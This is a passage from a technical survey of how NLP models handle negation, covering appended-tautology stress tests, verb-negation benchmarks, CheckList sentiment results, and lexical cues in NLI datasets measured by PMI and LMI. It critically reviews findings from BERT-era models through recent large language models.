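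The way crowdworkers wrote the training data may have strengthened the tendency. According to *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019), one easy way to write a neutral hypothesis is to add something to the premise, such as a cause. A hypothesis with a clause that has no counterpart in the premise looks like such an addition. The easy way to write a contradiction is to negate the premise, so "not" in those hypotheses usually applies to something the premise has mentioned, whereas in "and false is not true" it doesn't. A model could have learned to answer "contradiction" when it sees the premise's own words with a "not" among them. That pattern would lead it to answer "contradiction" for the hypothesis about *The Lion King*, which contains "no longer enthusiastically attended", but not because of an added "and false is not true".

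The position of the clause matters too. When Aspillaga and colleagues added five copies of "and true is true" to the premise, the three Transformers lost only 2 to 3 points. That makes sense if the models check whether the premise supports each part of the hypothesis. A premise can contain any amount of irrelevant material and still entail the hypothesis, but a clause added to the hypothesis needs support too.

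But overlap can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because XLNet's accuracy recovered when Aspillaga and colleagues appended more copies of the clause to the hypothesis, which lowered the overlap further.

*Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020) points out that the test is also limited because its only negation word is "not", so it can't detect a bias involving other words that are common in contradictions. The absence of extra "contradiction" answers therefore shows only that "not" didn't trigger them in one fixed phrase. It doesn't refute the error analysis of ordinary pairs, in which "no" was also a suspected cause of errors.

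### A gap in the training data

A model might fail the test because it can't process such sentences or because its training data contained none. To tell which, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned trained models on a few examples from a test and then measured them again. They argue that the training data is at fault if these examples close the gap without harming accuracy on ordinary pairs, and that the model is at fault if the gap remains.

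The more accurate model, ESIM, compares the premise and hypothesis word by word. Fine-tuning it on only 100 examples restored over 90 percent of the accuracy it had lost, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary pairs. This was true for both the negated clause and the control, which is further evidence that the two tests mostly expose the same weakness. By contrast, fine-tuning hardly helped with misspelled words.

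Liu and colleagues conclude that models fail on the two clauses because of gaps in the training data that are easy to fill. That conclusion is convincing but limited, because 100 examples with the same ending may teach a model only to ignore that ending. Naik and colleagues had already found that a model retrained on "and false is not true" still failed on "and green is not red".

### The test on large language models

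Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, applied the design to large language models, prompting them without any fine-tuning on MultiNLI. They took 3,000 pairs, balanced across the three labels, and added one of six clauses, chosen at random, to the end of each hypothesis. The clauses included "and false is not true", "and no square is a circle" and "and nothing comes from nothing". Using several clauses with different negation words avoids the main weakness of the 2018 test.

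The study has no exact control, but another of its tests comes close. That test adds five copies of a clause without "not", such as "and red is red", to the start or end of the premise or the hypothesis. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples and did not ask for reasoning.

| Model | Original | Five un-negated clauses | One negated clause | Extra loss with negated clause |
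|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 13.1 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 3.1 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 74.5 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 4.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 62.2 | 53.2 | 51.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 43.3 | 39.8 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 54.3 | 55.4 | 54.6 | 0.8 |

For four of the five models whose accuracy fell, most of the loss occurs without any negation, much as in 2018 and 2020. GPT-4 is the exception, losing 18 points with the un-negated clauses and another 13 with the negated one. Both GPT-4 and LLaMA2-13B answered "contradiction" more often on the negated pairs than on the originals, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the two models associate negation words with contradiction. Accuracy can conceal such a shift. LLaMA2-13B's score hardly changed, perhaps because it had been answering "entailment" too often before.

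A closer comparison for GPT-4 comes from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 scored 58.3 percent with the negated clause at the end of the hypothesis and 71.2 percent with five un-negated clauses there, apparently with the same prompts, which is again a gap of 13 points. Gemini-Pro did slightly better with the negated clause, scoring 65.2 percent compared with 62.4 percent for the un-negated clauses.

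GPT-4's extra loss is the strongest evidence from this kind of test that a model over-reacts to negation, but some of that loss may come from a faulty clause. One of the six endings is "and history never change", which is ungrammatical and isn't a tautology. A premise that entails the original hypothesis doesn't entail that history never changes, so "neutral" is a defensible answer to the combined hypothesis. About one pair in 18 is an entailed pair with this ending, so GPT-4 could lose up to 5.6 points for defensible answers if it answered "neutral" to all of them. None of the un-negated clauses has this problem. But the faulty clause can't explain the rise in "contradiction" answers.

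Yuan and colleagues also appended the negated clauses to film reviews from SST-2. The losses were much smaller, from 0.7 points for LLaMA2-70B to 8.0 for LLaMA2-7B, with GPT-4 falling from 93.0 to 90.2 percent. This fits the overlap explanation, because a review has no premise that has to support the added clause, but sentiment is also an easier task with only two labels. The models answered "negative" more often with the added clauses. An un-negated control would be needed to tell whether "not" was responsible or whether strange endings in general make a review seem less favourable.

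There seem to be no published results for the appended clause on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *NegNLI-BR* (2026), uses other sentences. It is a set of Portuguese NLI pairs that separates negations that affect the label from those that don't, and it includes neutral filler words for comparison. Many recent open models, including small ones, handled its negations well. Inside the models, negations that affect the label had a stable effect, distinct from that of other negations and filler. The negation in an appended tautology doesn't affect the label, so a model that distinguishes the two kinds should be less likely to give it too much weight.

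A model that understands "not" well might still answer "neutral". *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models handle negation in NLI by first looking for an event in the premise that matches the one in the hypothesis. If they find one, they compare whether the premise and hypothesis affirm or deny it. Otherwise they answer "unknown". Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, behaved largely as this rule predicts. A premise about a turbulent country contains no event that matches "false is not true", so a model that applied the rule to this added clause as well as to the original hypothesis could make the same mistake as the systems of 2018.

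## Negating the verb in sentiment, question and similarity datasets

Negating a verb can reveal that a model ignores "not", which appending a tautology cannot do. Moradi and Samwald negated verbs in five datasets whose tasks differ in how much a negation should affect the answer.

### How the program negates a verb

The program chooses its rule by the form of the verb. One of the sentences in WikiQA, a dataset of questions and possible answers, is "Some authors also define an alkali as a base that dissolves in water." The rule works on it as follows:

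1. The program tags "dissolves" as VBZ, the code for a present-tense verb in the third person singular.
2. The rule for VBZ replaces the verb with "does not" and the verb's basic form, which gives "does not dissolve".
3. The sentence now describes an alkali as a base that does not dissolve in water.

"Is" has the same code, but "does not be" would be nonsense, so "to be" needs its own rule. The alkali sentence also contains a second verb, "define", and negating that instead would produce a different claim, that some authors do not define an alkali this way.

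A person then has to choose the label. WikiQA pairs this sentence with a question about what alkali does to liquids, and a model has to pick the sentence that answers it. The negated sentence is false but still about what an alkali does in water, so careful readers could disagree about whether it counts as the answer. The annotators discarded nearly a third of the WikiQA items and film reviews they checked, but only 4 percent of the news sentences. Because they removed items that no label fitted, the 200 they kept for each dataset are probably clearer than negated sentences in general.

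BERT's reported accuracy of 84.6 percent on negated film reviews can't be its share of correct answers on exactly 200 items, because accuracy on 200 items can only change in steps of half a percentage point. Averaging over several training runs could produce such a figure, but Moradi and Samwald report only their first run. This unexplained discrepancy is another reason to give little weight to differences of a point or two.

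### Whether the answer should change

The table gives BERT's scores. They are accuracies or F1 scores, except for similarity, where they are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | Original | Verb tense changed | Verb negated | Word deleted | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type (TREC) | 90.4 | 89.0 | 89.1 | 75.1 | 65.7 |
| Sentiment (SST) | 92.2 | 90.1 | 84.6 | 73.7 | 67.5 |
| Names in news (CoNLL-2003) | 92.6 | 89.1 | 85.3 | 81.4 | 74.1 |
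| Sentence similarity (STS) | 82.5 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 72.6 | 69.4 |
| Answer selection (WikiQA) | 91.6 | 90.3 | 84.9 | 78.4 | 71.5 |

Changing the tense ("are" to "were", for example) is a useful control. It alters the verb, as negation does, but should leave the answers unchanged. The control is imperfect because Moradi and Samwald applied it to the whole test set without checking the results by hand.

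Negating the verb should almost never change a question's type. On TREC, BERT lost 1.3 points, as did ELMo, an older network that reads text word by word in both directions. RoBERTa lost 2.8 points and XLNet lost 2.6. None of the four did noticeably worse with a negated verb than with a changed tense, so they were not overly sensitive to negation here.

Negating the verb also shouldn't affect finding names in a news story, because "Paris" is a place either way. Yet all four models lost between 7.1 and 7.8 points. Changing the tense caused about half as large a loss for BERT, and repeating a word caused a larger one, lowering its score to 83.1. The more likely explanation is that unusual text disrupts the models, whether or not it contains "not". This result also conflicts with Moradi and Samwald's conclusion that models cope less well when negation matters more to the task, because BERT lost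 nearly as much on names, where negation doesn't matter, as on sentiment.

In answer selection, a negation can turn a right answer into a wrong one. BERT lost 6.7 points under negation and 1.3 under the change of tense, so the negation probably caused most of the loss. RoBERTa lost 8.4 points and ELMo 2.8, but RoBERTa still scored higher, at 86.5 against 82.7. Naturally occurring negations caused similar trouble in QNLI, the other question-answering dataset. Hossain and colleagues found that RoBERTa's F1 was 0.92 when the negation made no difference to the answer and 0.67 when it did. The lower score rests on only about 20 examples, because few of QNLI's negations affect the answer.

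Similarity was the hardest task for the models and also has the least certain labels. The pair "A man plays a trumpet" and "A man is playing the trumpet" has the top rating of 5. If the first sentence becomes "A man does not play a trumpet", the two share a subject but make opposite claims, and one reader might rate them 1 and another 3. Such disagreement could explain some of the 14 to 15 points each model lost. BERT also lost 7 points when only a tense changed, half as much as it lost with negation.

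Negation doesn't always make sentences less similar, either. Hossain and colleagues quote a pair in which Colin Powell says that contacts with Iran "would not stop" in one sentence and "would continue" in the other. People rated the pair 4.3 out of 5 for similarity. On pairs like this, where the negation matters, RoBERTa's correlation with human ratings was 0.57, compared with 0.92 on pairs without negation. Only about ten pairs qualified, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Other models evidently had trouble with negation too, because *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports drastic improvements on negation tests after extra training of text embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs compare to judge how similar two texts are.

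Deleting a word or substituting synonyms lowered scores more than negating the verb did in four of the five tasks, for every model. In the similarity task, negation lowered scores the most of the three. This ranking is weak evidence of how hard negation is to understand, because the other edits are often cruder. A deletion can remove the one word that determines the answer. The synonyms came from a dictionary database, which turned "precious stone" into "valued rock" and "diameter" into "diam". One stray letter lowered BERT's sentiment score to 77.1, well below its score with a negated verb.

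### Two sentiment labels or five

Moradi and Samwald describe their sentiment task as having five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive", but their accuracies suggest that it had two. Munikar, Shakya and Shrestha (2019) trained the large version of BERT on both the two-label and five-label versions of the dataset in *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT*. On whole reviews, it scored 93.1 percent with two labels and 55.5 percent with five. Moradi and Samwald's model, which was the same size, scored 92.2 percent, which fits only the two-label task. With five labels, BERT reached only 84.2 percent even when Munikar and colleagues counted every phrase within the reviews, which is easier.

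The description is still puzzling, because the training, development and test sets that Moradi and Samwald list add up to 11,855 reviews, the size of the full dataset, which includes the neutral reviews that the two-label version leaves out. Perhaps they listed the sizes for the full dataset but used the two-label version.

The correct label for a negated review depends on how many labels are available. "Not good" could reasonably be neutral on a five-point scale, but with two labels it has to be negative. In the two-label case, a model that scored 92.2 percent on the original reviews and ignored "not" would score 84.6 percent, the same as BERT, if negation reversed 9 percent of the labels. Moradi and Samwald don't report how many labels their annotators changed, so the score alone doesn't prove that BERT responded to the negations.

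It probably did, though. Hossain and colleagues found that 42.3 percent of the negations in SST-2 that use a separate word, such as "not" or "never", determine the label. If the same share of the inserted negations had reversed the label, a model that ignored them would have scored about 56 percent. They also found a moderate weakness with natural negations in film reviews. RoBERTa's F1 was 0.95 when the negation made no difference to the label and 0.86 when it did. This comparison is more reliable than those for QNLI and similarity because nearly 100 of the reviews contained a negation that affected the label.

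The other three models lost more than BERT on negated reviews. RoBERTa fell by 10.1 points, XLNet by 10.8 and ELMo by 12.2. All four were tested on the same 200 reviews, so the fact that they all fell doesn't rule out an unusually hard sample.

### Negation near the opinion word and far from it

Google's service failed on 76.4 percent of sentences from a CheckList template in which Ribeiro and colleagues put the negation directly before the opinion word, as in "I didn't love the food". It failed on only 15.0 percent of short sentences with a clear opinion and no negation, so the negation accounts for most of the failures.

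Other templates put the negation farther from the opinion word. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system got wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the three commercial services in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020, so the figures are weak evidence of how the companies' current services perform.

| Example | Correct answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
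|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | Negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | Negative | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

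The commercial services failed much more often when the negation was far from the word it negated. Microsoft's failed on fewer than a fifth of sentences like "The food is not poor" but on every sentence like the one about the awful plane. Random guessing among three labels would get only a third of the plane sentences wrong, so the services were making a consistent mistake.

A system could wrongly answer "negative" on the plane sentences either because it ignores "wasn't" and responds to "awful", or because it treats "wasn't" as a further bad sign. On the Tuesday sentences, a system that took "wouldn't" for a bad sign would tend to correctly answer "negative", so the near-total failure suggests that the systems did not apply the negation to "great".

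An added phrase about Tuesday might confuse a system even without a negation. Ribeiro and colleagues had a better control for the questions with one-word answers, since they also tested similar questions followed by "Yes". BERT and RoBERTa failed on 3.6 and 3.0 percent of the questions followed by "Yes", and on about 55 percent of those followed by "No". The comparison is less clear for Google's service, which already failed on 57.6 percent of the questions with "Yes".

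RoBERTa handled the distant negations much better than BERT in two of the three tests. A general bias towards positive answers can't explain this, because the correct answer is negative for the Tuesday sentences but not for the plane sentences. Both models learned sentiment from the same film reviews, so RoBERTa probably did better because of its longer pre-training.

These failures would have been hard to detect with an ordinary test set. On the SST-2 validation sentences that contain negation, BERT scored 91.5 percent and RoBERTa 93.9 percent, each within about a point of its overall accuracy.

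Ribeiro and colleagues also tested negation in pairs of questions, where the task is to decide whether both ask the same thing. RoBERTa made no mistakes on pairs with different meanings, such as "How can I become a biased person?" and "How can I become a person who is not biased?" But it failed on 88.6 percent of pairs with much the same meaning, such as those asking how to become "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative". A rule that two questions differ whenever only one contains "not" would produce this pattern. BERT's results were similar, with failure rates of 18.6 percent on the first kind of pair and 81.6 percent on the second.

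In a reading comprehension test, a large BERT model was given the text "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and the question "Who is not an actor?" It answered "Mark", and it failed on every item of this type. Matching "actor" in the question to "actor" in the text would produce that answer without any understanding of "not". When the negation was in the text instead of the question ("Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is."), the model failed on 67.5 percent of items. Some newer models also tend to give the un-negated answer, as Yoon and colleagues showed with factual questions in 2026.

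### Newer tests of negated reviews

In *Lightweight Adaptation of BERT for Negation Sentiment Classification* (2026), Tao and Kamata took SST-2 sentences of at most 12 words that contained exactly one word from a short list of opinion words, such as "good" or "boring". They excluded sentences that contained "but", "although" or "not". Their program then put "not" before the opinion word and reversed the label. This produced 400 pairs, half from positive sentences and half from negative ones.

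BERT labelled 99.75 percent of the original sentences correctly and 76.0 percent of the negated ones. The first figure overstates the model's accuracy, because the originals came from its training data. BERT scored 92.9 percent on reviews it had not seen, though these were probably harder than short sentences with one clear opinion word. The 76.0 percent is more informative than Moradi and Samwald's 84.6 percent because every label had changed. A model that ignored "not" would have got almost all the negated sentences wrong.

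BERT mislabelled 96 negated sentences, each time keeping the label it had correctly given the original. These are all under-reactions by the test's own labels, but some of those labels are doubtful. The program turned "occasionally enjoyable" into "occasionally not enjoyable" and relabelled it negative, but something that is only occasionally not enjoyable is usually enjoyable. Another sentence became "the people who not loved the 1989 paradiso will prefer this new version", which Tao and Kamata acknowledge is bad English and still sounds positive. After a short extra round of training, 95 of the 96 answers matched the test's labels, including the one for "occasionally not enjoyable", where BERT's first answer may have been better.

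Human writers can avoid such sentences. For *KOBEST* (2022), a set of Korean language tests partly inspired by CheckList, annotators wrote product reviews and then reversed their meaning by adding or removing negations.

Negated criticism is particularly difficult for tests that simply reverse labels. "Not bad" is mild praise, but with only two labels it has to count the same as "wonderful". *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (2024), a survey, describes research in which classifiers labelled sentences like "he is not too bad" as negative although they were fairly positive. Classifiers fail in the same way on CheckList's "The food is not poor".

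Negation inside a word can also mislead models. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) examined film reviews containing words with negative prefixes and suffixes, such as "un-" and "-less". Language models were more accurate on the negative reviews than on the positive ones, and the study concludes that these word parts are a stronger signal of negative sentiment than separate words like "not". A model that relied on this signal could misjudge a review that recommends a film to anyone "unfamiliar" with its subject. The difference in accuracy is only indirect evidence that models over-react to these word parts, since the positive reviews might be harder to classify for other reasons.

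Larger models do better on sentiment. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The best sentiment model scored 95.7 percent on film reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the sentiment, by negation or other means. Question pairs remained harder. All the models scored above 89 percent on the ordinary question-pair test, but none scored above 95 percent on as many as half of CheckList's 53 question-pair tests, and the gains from size levelled off.

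Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, gave CheckList's sentiment tests to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The harmonic mean of its accuracy on SST-2 and its average pass rate on CheckList was 93.07. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so the average pass rate must have been at least 87 percent. ChatGPT therefore can't have failed 90 to 100 percent of the cases in most of the tests, although it could still have done badly on one or two negation tests. Adding written rules for every test to the prompt, including rules about negation, lowered the harmonic mean to 89.4.

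Published results for newer large models rarely separate negation from other edits. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports 561,267 automated tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 on SST-2 and three other datasets, with an average failure rate of 18 percent. In a manual review of 937 of the failures, between 0 and 70 percent were false alarms, depending on the task and the kind of edit.

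## How word counts in training data become cues for labels

If "no" and "never" occur mostly under one label in the training data, a model can reduce its training errors by choosing that label whenever it sees them. Each word is then a cue, because its presence predicts the label whether or not it affects the meaning. In NLI, many cues come from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses.

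### How writers produced contradictions

SNLI's premises are photo captions, and crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for patterns in those hypotheses in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Workers had to write nearly 200,000 contradictions for SNLI, and they often did it the easy way, by negating something in the caption. The words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI.

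Workers also wrote contradictions using "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity in a photograph, and used a cat to contradict a dog. For neutral hypotheses, they often added an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", and for entailed ones they replaced "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their sample answers included "There are animals outdoors". But the sample contradiction, "The pets are sitting on a couch", contains no negation, so workers probably came up with "nobody" and "no" themselves.

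Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a simple model to show how such habits skew a dataset with two labels, A and B. Suppose that a word would occur equally often under both labels if people wrote without bias. Whenever a writer thinks of an example with this word and label B, however, they discard it with probability r and think of another. For every example of the word under A, only 1 − r examples under B survive, so

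- share of the word's examples with label A = 1 / (2 − r).

The share is 50 percent when r = 0 and 83 percent when r = 0.8. Collecting more examples from the same writers does not change the share.

Fact-checking datasets have the same problem. In FEVER, a model reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The dataset's writers produced false claims by altering true ones. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that when "did not" appears in a training claim, the label is "refutes" 83 percent of the time. The figure is 88 percent for "failed to" and also for "unable to".

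Language models produce similar patterns when they write the examples. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. Mistral 7B used "not" 8,068 times, and 94 percent of these uses were in contradictions, roughly one for every six contradictions it wrote. GPT-4 more often wrote contradictions by changing the activity, and its hypotheses contain the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

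### Measuring how strongly a word points to a label

The simplest measure of a word's class frequency is p(l | w), the share of the occurrences of word w that fall under label l. Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

- PMI(w, l) = log [p(w, l) / (p(w) × p(l))] = log [p(l | w) / p(l)].

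If three labels are equally common, a word spread evenly across them has a PMI of log 1, or 0, with each label. A word that occurs only in contradictions has the highest possible PMI with that label, which is log 3, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms.

A word that occurs only once in the dataset, in a contradiction, also reaches this maximum, although a single occurrence is no evidence of a pattern. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each word's count under each label before calculating PMI. Contradictions then make up 33.6 percent of the single-occurrence word's count instead of 100 percent, and its PMI is close to 0.

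Local mutual information (LMI) solves the problem differently, by multiplying PMI by the probability of seeing the word and the label together:

- LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log [p(l | w) / p(l)].

The probability p(w, l) is the number of times the word occurs under the label, divided by a total that is the same for every word, so ranking words by LMI is the same as ranking them by that count times PMI. The table shows this product for three words, using Proebsting and Poliak's counts from about 134,000 SNLI training pairs. It also includes an imaginary word that occurs once. The calculation assumes that each label makes up a third of the data. The counts are case-sensitive.

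| Word | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI | Occurrences in contradictions × PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary word | 1 | 100% | 1.10 | 1 |
| "No" | 134 | 93% | 1.03 | 128 |
| "Nobody" | 592 | 93% | 1.03 | 565 |
| "sleeping" | 1,747 | 84% | 0.92 | 1,356 |

PMI ranks the imaginary word first and "sleeping" last, while LMI reverses the order. "No" and "Nobody" have the same PMI, but "Nobody" has more than four times the LMI because it is more than four times as common. Frequency has the same effect in FEVER, where 90 percent of the occurrences of "yet to" are under "refutes", compared with 83 percent for "did not", but "did not" has about twice the LMI.

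A very common word can have a high LMI even if it is only slightly skewed toward one label, because its large count makes up for its low PMI. A word with high LMI therefore may not reliably predict the label. LMI is useful for finding cues that could affect many predictions, and PMI for finding cues that nearly always give the right label.

"Not" seems to be a weaker cue for contradiction in SNLI than "nobody". Proebsting and Poliak list the ten most frequent words with at least 80 percent of their occurrences in contradictions. "No" is on the list with 134 occurrences, but "not" isn't. SNLI's writers must have used "not" far more than 134 times, so its share in contradictions was probably below 80 percent. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not" with "nobody", "no" and "never" among the main words that lead a model trained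 on SNLI hypotheses alone to predict contradiction. If "not" is similarly spread across labels in MultiNLI, that may partly explain why appending "and false is not true" produced so few extra "contradiction" answers.

### How much the hypothesis gives away

Nobody can tell from "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" alone whether it contradicts a premise, so a model that beats chance without seeing any premises must be using cues or general knowledge. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in hypotheses, without their premises. It labelled 67.0 percent of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9 percent on the genres used in training and 52.3 percent on others, compared with about 35 percent for the most common label.

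Negation words can account for only a small part of this. "No" and "Nobody" together occur 726 times in Proebsting and Poliak's 134,000 SNLI pairs, so they could indicate the label of only about one pair in 200. Gururangan and colleagues note that even the most informative words are not very frequent, and that sentence length also helps predict labels, because neutral hypotheses tend to be long. When Proebsting and Poliak limited a classifier to the ten most informative words, it was barely more accurate on SNLI than always guessing the most common label. On hypotheses written by language models, ten words gave over 60 percent accuracy. With all the words available, BERT reached 86 to 96 percent on those hypotheses and 72 percent on SNLI.

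How a dataset was made affects how well a model can predict its labels from the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. The model beat the most common label by about 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MultiNLI, whose hypotheses people had written to fit a label. It gained nothing on three of the five datasets in which people had only judged existing pairs of sentences. It gained a lot on one of the other datasets for a different reason. The hypotheses there included "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which a model can label correctly using general knowledge about experts and campaigns.

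Fact-checking shows a similar contrast. Given only the claims, BERT scored 61.7 percent on FEVER, where always giving the same answer would have scored 33.3 percent. The claims in *AmbiFC* (2021) come from real questions people asked. On these claims alone, BERT scored 71.7 percent, only 3.1 points above the 68.6 percent it would have scored by always choosing the more common of "supported" and "refuted".

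A dataset can still contain cues even if a model that sees only the hypotheses scores poorly. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with altered SNLI pairs that contain one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. The code reveals the label only when the two words are combined, so a hypothesis-only model can't use it. A model that sees both sentences could use it to get every label right without understanding either sentence.

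### Do models trained on full pairs use the cues?

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a high score without premises shows that the cues exist, but not that an ordinary model relies on them. Gururangan and colleagues investigated this by splitting the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. ESIM, a model trained on full pairs, scored 92.6 percent on SNLI's easy pairs and 71.3 percent on the hard ones. On MultiNLI the scores were 86.2 and 59.3 percent. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues. That is plausible, but the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, such as an unclear relation between the two sentences. ESIM's scores on the hard pairs are still well above chance, so it must have used more than the cues the hypothesis-only classifier found.

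Gardner and colleagues measured the effect of single words more directly. They gave one-word inputs to an SNLI-trained version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. On average, the model's probability for contradiction was 12.5 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to that label than for the 50 with the weakest. The model had evidently learned the association, but the effect could be different in a full sentence because one-word inputs are so unlike real sentence pairs.

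In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) studied full sentences. They ranked the words in the training data by LMI for each label and called the top 5 percent the "head". It consisted mostly of function words, punctuation, numbers and negation words. They then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each word in a training example contributed to the model's prediction. This method changes a blank input step by step into the real one, measures at each step how sensitive the probability of the correct label is to each word, and adds up the results.

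The most influential word was in the head in 25.3 percent of MultiNLI examples and 10.8 percent of FEVER examples. At least one of the three most influential words was in the head in 66.0 percent of MultiNLI examples and 31.4 percent of FEVER examples. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that models overuse words with high LMI. But they don't report how often a randomly chosen word falls in the head, and function words and punctuation make up a large part of ordinary English. A random word from a MultiNLI pair might fall in the head a quarter of the time or more, in which case the 25.3 percent figure would not indicate a preference for those words.

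Du and colleagues also found that the most influential word was usually in the part that people had written. In MultiNLI, that part is the hypothesis, which contained the most influential word in 75.8 percent of entailed pairs, 94.6 percent of contradictions and 96.3 percent of neutral pairs. These figures are weak evidence that the model largely ignores the premise, because Du and colleagues applied their measurement only to the last part of the network, which receives BERT's output for each word. By that stage, the output for a word in the hypothesis already contains information from the premise.

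Du and colleagues also report that models learn cues early in training. They scored every training example for how far the model seemed to rely on cues, split the examples into two halves, and trained on the high-scoring half first. Accuracy on new examples rose over the first five checks, then fell over the next five, as the model trained on the other half. However, an example got a higher score if the model treated it similarly after the first pass through the data and at the end of training, so the high-scoring half consisted partly of examples the model had learned early, whether or not they contained cues. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022), a survey, cites other evidence for early learning, from reading comprehension models that learned a shortcut (a rule based on such cues) within the first few training steps.

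The 2021 study's clearest evidence that counts alone can create a cue is an experiment with a rare quotation mark, which has no bearing on whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers put the mark at the start of the hypothesis in 10 percent of MultiNLI's entailed training pairs, or about 13,000 examples, and trained a small version of BERT on the data. When they put the same mark in every hypothesis of a test set, the model answered "entailment" every time, so it got all the entailed pairs right and all the others wrong. Negation words in real datasets are less strongly tied to one label, and they do bear on the meaning, so their effect should be weaker.

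### The argument test and the word "not"

The best-known case of "not" as a cue comes from a test of reasoning about arguments, introduced in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017). Each item contains a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could link the reason to the claim. The model has to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim, while the other makes it support the opposite. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that nobody has to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't send people on to Google, and the alternative is that they all do.

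Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained the large version of BERT on this task 20 times. Its best run scored 77 percent, only three points below the average for untrained people. This surprised them, because the task requires knowledge that the items don't supply, and there were only 1,210 training examples. When they looked at the items that were easy for BERT, they noticed that it seemed to respond to certain words in the warrants, especially "not".

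They defined three quantities for a cue k in a dataset with n items:

- applicability α = number of items in which k occurs in exactly one of the two warrants;
- productivity π = share of those α items in which the warrant with k is correct;
- coverage ξ = α / n.

Productivity above one half means that following the cue is better than guessing, and coverage indicates how often a model could follow it. If a model always picks the warrant with the cue and guesses when the cue doesn't apply, its expected accuracy is

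- ξπ + (1 − ξ) / 2.

"Not" was the strongest single-word cue that Niven and Kao found. The last column of the table applies the formula to their figures.

| Part of the dataset | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 60% |
| Validation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 52% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57% |

Over the whole dataset, the rule scores 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57 percent, which is better than guessing but far below BERT's 77 percent.

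Niven and Kao tested how much BERT depended on cues in general by removing parts of the argument and retraining it. With only the two warrants, and no claim or reason to connect, its best run scored 71 percent. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Together these figures add up to 77 percent, BERT's best score with the full argument, so they concluded that cues account for its entire performance.

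The sum is unconvincing because it uses the best of many runs in each condition, and the typical runs don't follow the same pattern. BERT's median score was 71.2 percent with the whole argument and 67.5 percent with only the warrants, but it fell to 57.4 percent with the reason and warrants and to 50.3 percent with the claim and warrants. The experiment does show that BERT could get most of its score without an argument to assess.

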